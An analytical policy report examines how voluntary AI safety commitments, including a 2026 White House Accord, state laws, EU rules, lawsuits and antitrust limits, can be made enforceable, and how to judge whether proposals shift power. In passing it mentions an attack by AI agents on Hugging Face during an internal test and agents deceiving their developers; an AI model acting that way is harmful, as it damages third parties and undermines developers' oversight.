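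The strongest verb, "committed", applies to minimum standards that the companies will write themselves. A company could set a standard of reviewing its monitoring records once a year and have it in place by 31 January without changing anything. The roadmap is similarly weak because its deadline is for announcing a timeline, and a company could announce one that ended in 2029.

The deadlines are also awkward because the auditor is due in January, a month before the minimum standards. She may have to assess controls that month without an agreed measure of what is good enough. She could also use the time to influence the standards before they are set, if the company lets her.

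The December deadline to hire an auditor may add very little for Anthropic and OpenAI, since both had announced outside evaluators by mid-November and linked them to the Accord. The word "hire" is open to dispute because METR takes no payment for its assessments, but Anthropic could point to Accenture and OpenAI to its other assessors. The deadline matters more for any signatory that has not yet brought in an outside evaluator on similar terms.

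Even so, the Accord became considerably more precise in nine weeks. In September, it set no date for "partnering" with an auditor, so a company could have put it off indefinitely. By December, the White House had told the public when to start asking whether companies had done it.

### Measured against the six tests

If OpenAI refused to widen Apollo's access next year, Apollo could complain in its reports, but customers, investors and officials would have to decide whether the complaint mattered to them. The table applies the six tests of a binding commitment to the terms the parties had announced by early December 2026.

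| Test | Anthropic and its evaluators | OpenAI and its assessors | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named party owes the act | Yes, Anthropic | Yes, OpenAI | Yes, six companies |
| The act is definite | Mostly for METR, though Anthropic decides when to share architecture | Partly; fairly clear for Apollo, vague for Goodfire | Partly; hiring an auditor is definite, "robust" controls are not |
| It has a date or trigger | Yes, METR's access had begun by 15 October | Partly; Apollo's pilot lasts four months, while some of METR's work was only planned | Yes for the first steps, but one date is only an aim |
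| Outsiders can see whether it happened | Largely; METR can publish and criticise redactions, but SecureBio needs approval | Partly; Apollo can report refusals and explain redactions | Partly; a company can name its auditor without publishing the audit |
| Someone else can invoke it | METR can protest publicly | Assessors have a process for disputes | The White House can ask for progress but cannot enforce the text |
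| A breach costs more than it gains | Uncertain; the main cost is to reputation | Uncertain; the main cost is to reputation | Doubtful; there is no penalty, only bad publicity and the president's displeasure |

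## How voluntary promises become enforceable

The White House cannot fine a company that breaks the Accord, but others can enforce some of AI companies' promises. A legislature can require a company to follow its own safety policy. Older laws also let regulators, investors, accident victims and business partners bring claims over certain broken promises.

| Route | Who can enforce it | Against what | Penalty |
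|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | State attorney general | Failing to publish or follow a safety policy, making misleading statements about it, or not reporting incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | State attorney general | Much the same, plus skipping a yearly audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
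| EU AI Act and its code of practice | European Commission | Breaching the Act's duties, which the code spells out | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | Deceiving customers | Often an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| Securities law | Securities regulators, investors | Misleading investors about something important | Fines and damages |
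| Negligence | People who suffer harm | Carelessness that caused the harm | Damages |
| Contracts | The other party | Breaking a term | Damages or a court order |
| Charters and undertakings | Directors, some shareholders, attorneys general | Breaking the company's own rules of governance | Court orders, dismissal of managers |

### State laws on safety policies

SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the law's term for a safety policy. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September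 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of models a company uses only internally.

The words "comply with" matter most because they make it illegal in California for a company to ignore a policy it wrote itself, which in 2025 was just a broken promise. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue for it. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards OpenAI's framework required, the group could send its evidence to the attorney general but couldn't sue under SB 53.

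SB 53 largely lets each company decide what its policy says, which could encourage vaguer policies. A company that writes "we will pause if an outside laboratory finds X" takes on a legal risk that it could almost entirely avoid by writing "we will consider outside findings where appropriate".

A company can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a literal reading, a company could drop a testing rule on Monday, release an untested model on Tuesday and tell the public four weeks later. A court might decide that the published version applies until the company publishes a new one, but the legislature could have avoided the question by requiring advance notice.

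The duty to report incidents is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. The attack by AI agents on Hugging Face seems to have hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion of damage. Such an attack would count only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalty clause, New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), also covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The clause adds a higher penalty cap for repeat violations, and the Act gives private individuals no right to sue.

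Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). They should make it much more likely that someone discovers a broken rule, which is the weakest part of enforcement when only the company can see what it did. But a compliance audit compares a company's conduct with its own policy, so a company with an undemanding policy could pass every year.

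### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, points out in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the Act words these duties broadly and leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice.

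A company that signs and follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can use the code to show that it is meeting its duties under the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta announced it would in July 2025, must show this some other way. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but a signatory that ignored the safety chapter would lose its easiest defence if the European Commission opened a case. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these companies on 2 August 2026.

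The code also shows how exceptions can weaken a firm rule. It requires outside evaluation of the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so a company might use the second exception fairly often.

European law covers more models than the state laws do. The four duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. In May 2026, CSIS found public estimates that put only three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. Many developers don't publish how much computing power they use, so the true numbers are probably higher.

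### What the fines could deter

Keeping a promise is worthwhile when p × L ≥ g, where g is the gain from breaking it, p is the chance that someone establishes the breach, and L is the resulting loss. In the earlier example, a company could gain $500 million by skipping a promised test and releasing a model three months early. Suppose its annual revenue is $40 billion.

Under SB 53, the penalty L is $1 million for one violation. Even if the company were certain to be caught, the expected penalty p × L would be only 0.2% of the gain. The company earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. The attorney general would have to prove 500 separate violations for the fines to equal the gain, so the fine alone could not deter the company.

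The maximum fine under the AI Act is 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion for this company. That would offset the gain if the company expected at least a 42% chance of paying it, which could deter a large developer, especially one with on-site evaluators. But the Commission can impose a smaller fine. If the company expected to pay half the maximum, the chance would have to be at least 83%.

The maximum European fine grows with revenue, so it is a weak deterrent for young developers. A company with $12 billion in revenue would face at most $360 million, too little to offset a $500 million gain even if the fine were certain. For companies with revenue below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which a start-up could quickly raise from investors, even though it might still train a dangerous model.

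L includes more than fines, because the Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. If Europe supplied a quarter of the company's revenue and every product there depended on the model, three months without it would cost $2.5 billion, and a 20% chance of that loss would be enough. SB 53 probably works mainly through reputation, because a court can confirm an accusation that the company could otherwise dispute.

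Lawmakers in both states had considered higher caps. A California Legislature analysis records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York lowered its own from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of computing power, with ceilings of 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the ceilings would have been $100 million and $300 million. These sums would still have been smaller than the gain in the example, but large enough to get the attention of a company's directors.

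### Misleading customers and investors

Regulators can apply old laws to new conduct. Wildeford gives the example of a political consultant who used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting. The consultant was fined $6 million under a 1991 law on telephone calls.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices. Suppose an AI company advertises that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, but skips the test for two models. The FTC wouldn't have to show that the advertisement was a contract or that either model hurt anyone. Its case would be much harder to prove if the company had said that it "aims" to have every model tested.

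The penalty often comes in two stages, first an order and then a fine for violating it. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. The settlement placed the company under an order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating that order. No law had required Facebook to make the privacy promise, but breaking it became very expensive. The process took seven years, during which an AI company could release many generations of models.

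Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. An investigation can end without charges, so it is too early to count this as enforcement of any safety promise. The probe does make it more likely that a broken promise will be detected, because the agency can demand internal documents that customers and journalists never see.

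SB 53 adds its own ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company follows its framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The exemption would protect a company that sincerely misread its own policy and told the public it had complied. The attorney general could still act on the underlying breach, because the exemption covers only the statement.

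Investors can sue over false statements too, and the sums may be larger. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, a 1% fall would cost shareholders almost $10 billion, though only some of them could claim damages. As the company prepares to sell shares to the public, it has a strong reason to describe its safety practices accurately.

Vague promises give investors little protection. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's ethics code, which he had publicly championed, and shareholders sued. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because such codes express aspirations and don't guarantee that everyone will comply. Courts might treat a safety policy full of "we aim to" the same way. Investors also have to show that they lost money, and they might have gained if skipping a test brought a product to market sooner and nothing went wrong.

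### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused the harm. According to Wildeford, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, argues that AI developers could be liable if they carelessly create a computer worm that spreads, build a system that pursues its goals in harmful ways, or fail to install reasonable safeguards against criminals.

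Common practice can raise the standard of reasonable care even for a company that promised nothing, but courts can also require more than common practice. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. AI companies therefore can't protect themselves completely from liability by agreeing on low standards.

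A company's own policy may be evidence against it, although courts don't usually treat an internal rule as the legal standard. A company that promises ten tests and runs eight may look worse in court than one that promises five and runs five, so lawyers may advise companies to promise less.

Damages can be enormous, but the chance that a developer will have to pay them is often low. Someone harmed by a cyberattack would have to trace it to a particular model and show that the missing safeguard would have stopped it. The RAISE Act expressly leaves developers free to argue that somebody else was responsible. After a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the company owned, so the prospect of a lawsuit can't fully deter companies from taking the worst risks.

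### Contracts, charters and attorneys general

A contract lets the other party enforce a promise. A hospital, for example, could require that every model an AI company supplies first pass an outside test. If the company sent an untested model, the hospital could sue or cancel the contract. Large customers are well placed to ask for such terms, because losing their business may cost the company more than a court would award. But the hospital could waive the term in exchange for a discount, and patients would usually have no say.

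After its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI no longer had sole control over some of its promises. Attorneys general oversee charities on the public's behalf, and OpenAI's business had grown inside one, so the company had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she did not object to the plan and published the undertakings she had obtained.

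OpenAI's nonprofit foundation keeps the sole power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can block a model's release. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

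These undertakings meet two of the tests of a binding commitment better than any of the companies' safety policies do. An outsider with legal authority can invoke them, and OpenAI can't quietly rewrite them before a launch. However, they specify who may halt a release but not when a halt is required. If the committee approved a dangerous model in good faith, an attorney general might have nothing to enforce.

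Shareholders also have some power. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own 2% of such a company can sue to enforce that duty. Once the company is listed on a major exchange, the threshold becomes 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At a $965 billion valuation, 2% of Anthropic is $19.3 billion, so a listing would let thousands more people sue it. People without shares still couldn't sue, and most shareholders would presumably put profit ahead of the public purpose.

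### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, would put much of this into federal law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026), large developers would have to publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it, and undergo a yearly audit. The minimum requirements would close a gap in SB 53, under which a company can comply by writing an empty policy and following it.

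The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. Safeguards would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is very loose, since two honest experts could disagree about whether faster drug discovery justifies a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

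Ordinary violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. For the company with $500 million to gain, a 90-day breach would cost at most $90 million, which would not offset the gain even if punishment were certain. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and defying the order would carry fines of up to $10 million a day. The maximum over 90 days would be $900 million, enough to offset the gain if there were at least a 56% chance of enforcement. Wilful defiance would also be a crime, and executives may fear prison more than a fine that the company pays.

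As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, a restriction known as preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan outlined a different version on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws in force. She had not released its full text by the end of November.

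The bill was still not law in early December. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when every unpassed bill lapses and has to be reintroduced.

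A rival proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, has higher penalties. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which happened a few days before the bill, began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

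### Does voluntary practice prepare law or cap it?

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, the European code and a framework Anthropic drafted for legislators. It found that the most demanding bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". All nine included safety policies, risk assessment, risk reduction and publication.

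In the hopeful view, companies try a practice voluntarily, it proves workable, and legislators then require it of everyone. California's legislature described almost exactly this process when it passed SB 53. It found that major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law then required the others to follow the practice and made it harder for developers already doing so to stop.

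On a pessimistic reading, a proposal becomes law only if companies already do what it requires, so they can limit future law by limiting what they volunteer. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their models completely, but none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. New York dropped a similar duty from its bill, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the bill also lost its protections for whistleblowers.

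Illinois is evidence that voluntary promises do not strictly limit what law can require. The state enacted an audit requirement after similar proposals had failed in two larger states. Anthropic already commissioned a yearly outside review of its main procedures, but most of its competitors had made no such promise. The case suggests that legislators can hold all companies to the standard of the most careful one, which makes that company's example valuable. It is weaker evidence that they can require more than any company already does.

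The similarity between industry practice and law also doesn't prove that the practice shaped the law. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, academics and campaigners contributed to laws on both sides of the Atlantic. Practice and law may look alike because the same people thought both were feasible. Modest bills can still fail. A Utah bill that required safety plans and incident reports passed a committee without dissent, then failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

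If Congress made today's common practice law and preempted stricter state rules, states could no longer raise the standard, as Illinois did with audits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) makes this objection to the longer draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. He calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. For three years, the draft would have displaced state laws on how companies build models. Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of the Utah bill, called three years "a lifetime in AI" at a December debate, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

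Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued in the same debate that conflicting state rules burden companies, especially small ones. This concern is fair for AI law in general, but less so for laws whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also finds that the three state laws share a core template. A federal minimum that allowed stricter state laws would keep most of this consistency while letting states experiment.

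The administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some of them as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported. The FTC is also the agency that could punish companies for deceptive safety claims.

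### Voluntary access and export controls

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The White House had briefly considered something stronger. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reported to have found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing such models only after "they've been proven safe".

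On 12 June, however, the government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CSIS cites this as a sign that the administration's dislike of regulation has limits. A company deciding whether to refuse a voluntary examination now has to consider that the same government can cut it off from most of the world's customers.

This pressure can make a company cooperate when no law requires it to. The loss, L in the inequality, could be billions of dollars. But the company can't predict what would trigger it, because no published rule connects export controls to the voluntary scheme. Anthropic had already agreed to let the government test its models before release, and the directive still affected it. If a company may lose its foreign customers whether or not it cooperates, the threat gives it less reason to cooperate.

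A statute with a $1 million fine is a weak deterrent, but a company can read it, prepare for it and appeal to a court. Export controls are a much stronger deterrent, but they are a less reliable way to make a company keep a particular promise, since officials could also use them in unrelated disagreements.

### When rivals promise together

Antitrust law limits what companies can promise one another. Anthropic can decide on its own to delay a model for three months, but if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree that each will delay, customers could accuse them of conspiring to restrict output. A successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses, and in serious cases the government can prosecute the companies and their executives.

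Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, which they defended by arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would have better arguments for a narrow agreement on testing, but an agreement simply to train models more slowly would look much more like the restraints that courts condemn.

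An antitrust investigation can discourage companies from making voluntary commitments, even if no case follows. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government was planning. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation and dropped it about five months later without bringing a case, but the carmakers still had to hire lawyers to defend the agreement.

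There are good reasons for this suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting the charge. A safety pact among AI companies could similarly become a way to avoid safety spending that none of them wanted to take on alone. It could also shut out a new competitor that had not helped write the rules.

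Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department to review a planned agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it. Congress can also create an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. President Trump's endorsement of the Accord doesn't create an exemption, because a president can't suspend the Sherman Act. The signatories can safely promise the public that each will hire an auditor, but meeting to write common standards is riskier, particularly if those standards determine when a model may go on sale. They are free to lobby together for a law requiring all of them to slow down.

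## Criteria for judging whether a proposal shifts power

A law can require an AI company to keep its commitments without taking any power from it. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers follow their safety policies but lets them write the policies and decide which models to release. To judge whether a proposal shifts power, readers need a definition of power that they can apply using documents and events.

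### What counts as power

In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl measured power by who got their way when people openly disagreed. In New Haven, Connecticut, he found that different people prevailed on redevelopment, schools and party nominations, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. The method also works for AI companies. If a regulator wants to delay a model and the company releases it on schedule, the company had the power to decide.

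This method misses disputes that never reach a decision, an objection Bachrach and Baratz raised in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). According to Understanding Society's *Lukes on power* (2010), they held that people have power if they create, even unconsciously, barriers to the public airing of a conflict. For example, an AI company could let the public vote on how its chatbot talks and accept every result, while giving the public no say in whether it releases the next model.

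A question that nobody was allowed to raise may leave no record. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the idea of nondecisions had not become a useful tool, partly because it failed to separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community works. A researcher can avoid much of this problem by starting from demands that people actually made. If campaigners published a proposal for compulsory audits and a company worked to stop it, both the demand and the opposition are on record.

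Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013) quotes him asking whether "the supreme exercise of power" is to get others to want what you want them to want. This form of power is the hardest to check for because its results can look the same as free choice. Voters may come to see a public wealth fund as the natural answer to job losses because AI companies kept talking about it, or because they considered the alternatives and liked it best. Lukes's idea is a good reason to look closely at who sets the agenda, but it doesn't give readers a separate test.

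Economists add a form of power that comes from ownership. No contract can cover every situation, so somebody has to decide what it leaves out. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call this authority the residual rights of control and argue that it belongs to the asset's owner. Their example is a publisher who has ordered a fixed number of books from a printer and then wants more.

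Suppose a publisher's contract with a printer doesn't mention a second run, which would earn $20,000 more than it costs to print. If the publisher owns the press, it can print the books and keep the $20,000. If the printer owns the press, it can refuse, so the publisher might have to offer it half. Owning the press would then be worth $10,000 to the printer, even though the agreed price of the first run is the same either way.

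An AI company has residual control over its models, meaning it decides everything about them that no law, contract or enforceable promise covers. That is why Apollo Research needs OpenAI's agreement to look beyond the models named in its terms. Grossman and Hart note that even the right to audit may sometimes be residual, in which case outsiders can't secure it through a contract.

### Why money and control can move separately

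Grossman and Hart use shoemaking to distinguish ownership from payment. In the eighteenth century, much of the work moved from people's homes to factories. A worker might earn the same amount per shoe in both places, but the move to the factory gave its owner control of the machines.

A proposal may also make citizens richer without giving them more influence over AI. A public fund that received 5% of an AI company's shares without voting rights would get $5 of every $100 in dividends and no say in what the company built. If the shares carried votes, a majority shareholder could still outvote the fund. Conversely, a proposal could give citizens a veto without paying them anything. Some governments that privatised companies kept a "golden share", a single share of almost no financial value that let them block a takeover.

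### Six criteria

These ideas suggest six criteria. Decision rights correspond to the open disagreements Dahl described, and the agenda to the hidden ones Bachrach and Baratz described. The criteria of resources and permanence come from the economics of ownership. Information is needed to use any of the others well, and the effect on rivals shows whether a company gains from the rule it proposes.

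| Criterion | Test question | An example that passes | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | Can an outsider say no? | A company needs a regulator's approval to release a model | A panel gives advice that the company must "consider" |
| Resources | Is the transfer large relative to the company? | A company worth $500 billion gives away 10% of its shares | The same company gives $1 million in grants |
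| Information | Can outsiders learn what the company would rather withhold? | An inspector chooses which test records to read | The company chooses which results to publish |
| Permanence | Can the company take it back? | An independent trust owns the shares outright | A company can end a researcher's access at 30 days' notice |
| Agenda | Who chose the question and the options? | A citizens' panel chooses the subject, and the company must answer publicly | A company asks users how polite its chatbot should be |
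| Rivals | Does the rule burden competitors more than its author? | A fee rises in proportion to computing power | A licence costs every developer the same and exempts existing models |

A good test of a decision right is what happens if the outsider does nothing. The company needs the outsider's consent only if the model then stays unreleased. OpenAI's June blueprint would let the company go ahead once a deadline passes, so it wouldn't require consent. Who appoints the outsider also matters, because a company that can replace a panel after an unwelcome vote has given up little power. A regulator with only a veto can block a release but can't order the company to study a neglected danger, although the company may offer to do so in return for approval.

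A transfer of resources needs to be compared with both the company's resources and the recipient's. For a company worth $500 billion, $1 million is 0.0002% of its value, so giving it away has no effect on what the company can do. But a $70,000 grant would double the income of a watchdog with an annual income of $70,000. A small transfer can therefore change who takes part in a debate without weakening the company.

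Disclosure rules can look strong and still fail. European data centres report on their environmental performance, but *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (Nemitz, 2026) cites findings by Investigate Europe, the Guardian and other media that Microsoft and a trade group, DigitalEurope, secured a provision making the figures for each data centre confidential. In the Netherlands, Microsoft and Google submitted blank forms or no data on energy use, citing business confidentiality. The companies may fear that rivals could use the figures to work out their capacity. But people who live near a data centre can't use a national total to check whether it has kept its promises about energy.

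Permanence depends on effects as well as on contract terms. A company can end a researcher's access, but people will still know what she has already published. A company that releases a model's weights can take down the download page, but it can't recall the copies people have already made. Permanence isn't always desirable, since a trust with incompetent trustees may be very hard to reform.

The agenda criterion is easier to apply with a list of what outsiders were asking for before the company published its proposal. If ten groups had asked for limits on mergers and the company's consultation offers a choice between three kinds of tax credit, the company has narrowed the debate. Leaving out a demand is only weak evidence that the company intended this, because no paper can cover everything, but lobbying against the demand is much stronger evidence.

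A proposal's burden on rivals should be compared with what each company can afford. A licence that costs $20 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $40 billion, but 4% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million, which is a share 80 times larger. Exempting existing models would widen this gap, because the established company could keep selling its old models without a licence.

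Counting how many criteria a proposal meets would be misleading because some criteria depend on others. A committee with a firm veto will rarely use it if the company prepares everything the committee reads. But a large gift of money is valuable to its recipients even if the company keeps control of every decision.

### Binding rules that protect incumbents

A commitment is binding if someone can detect a breach and impose serious consequences for it. Even a binding commitment may strengthen the companies it regulates, so judging whether it shifts power requires comparing what each party can do before and after it takes effect.

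Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the work of the economist Sam Peltzman. In the United States, a company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and large, established firms can bear that cost far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their high costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. The rules in both cases were binding, and the drug regulator can reject a drug from even the largest firm, but the rules also reduced the competition that large firms faced.

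Such a rule may still be worth having, because patients may be better off with fewer drug companies and fewer dangerous drugs. Failing the rivals criterion is a reason to look for a cheaper way to get the same protection, such as a public laboratory that tests small companies' products for free.

A grant can strengthen a critic even if it binds nobody. Suppose an AI company gives an economist $70,000 to study a tax it has proposed. She finds that the company itself would pay almost nothing, and the company refuses to fund her again, which breaks no promise. A legislator can still use her study to write a better tax, provided she was free to publish it.

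### OpenAI and the California bills

Lobbying is useful evidence about the agenda because it shows how a company responds to specific rules that others have written. The lobbying record includes letters and public statements, but also accusations by opponents, which deserve less weight until documents support them.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter, which was copied to the governor. OpenAI supported the aim of safe development but argued that federal agencies should handle biological, nuclear and similar risks because these were matters of national security. It warned that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

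Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. This was slightly unfair, because the company had objected to giving enforcement to the state's attorney general and a new state board. But it had said little against what developers would have to do. Salvaggio offers the sympathetic reading that OpenAI may have rejected the state as the venue rather than the bill's goals.

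That reading would be more convincing if OpenAI had backed an equivalent federal rule. It named three federal bills it supported, but by its own description, one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, and the other two dealt with access to research resources and with education. OpenAI also cited the voluntary commitments of 2023 and President Biden's executive order as existing federal efforts, so voluntary promises were part of its argument against a binding law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, five months after the letter. OpenAI couldn't have known the election result, but it could have known that a president can revoke an order much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

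The governor vetoed the bill. Salvaggio and Nemitz both treat OpenAI's lobbying as part of the reason, but its effect is hard to isolate because Meta, Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's delegation in Congress also opposed the bill. The letter still meets the agenda criterion because it shows that OpenAI tried to keep a definite option from becoming law.

The dispute over SB 53, which California did pass, rests more on allegations. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode has accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill while legislators were debating it. He also alleged that the company used its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics, including Encode, and implied that Musk was secretly funding the group. Kwon replied publicly in October 2025 that Encode had supported Musk's side in court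 and that its funding raised legitimate questions. A company in a lawsuit may ask who is paying its opponents' allies, so the questions alone don't establish an attempt to intimidate. They could still discourage a small group that has to pay lawyers to answer them.

### The European code

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, investigated how companies shaped the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Nemitz, they found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped weaken the code's obligations on copyright and the risk of discrimination. Regulators had good reason to consult developers, who know which tests are feasible. The groups' complaint is more serious if the companies had better access to the drafters than their critics did.

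Nemitz also cites Altman's public threat in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Altman said within days that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI later signed the finished code, but that doesn't show whether the company had helped to weaken it.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Election spending can affect the agenda before anyone drafts a bill. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman and lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reported that Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the AI industry, spent more than $8 million to defeat him. With most votes counted, he had lost the 23 June Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. He was the only candidate the committee had opposed.

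The committee's backers include the venture capital firm a16z, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Goldman describes Brockman as the biggest donor and says people consider Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, a force behind the effort. Brockman's support is documented, but Lehane's role is less certain, and a donation by an executive doesn't prove that OpenAI directed the campaign. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Bores said its funders wanted to prevent "any regulation of their industry whatsoever".

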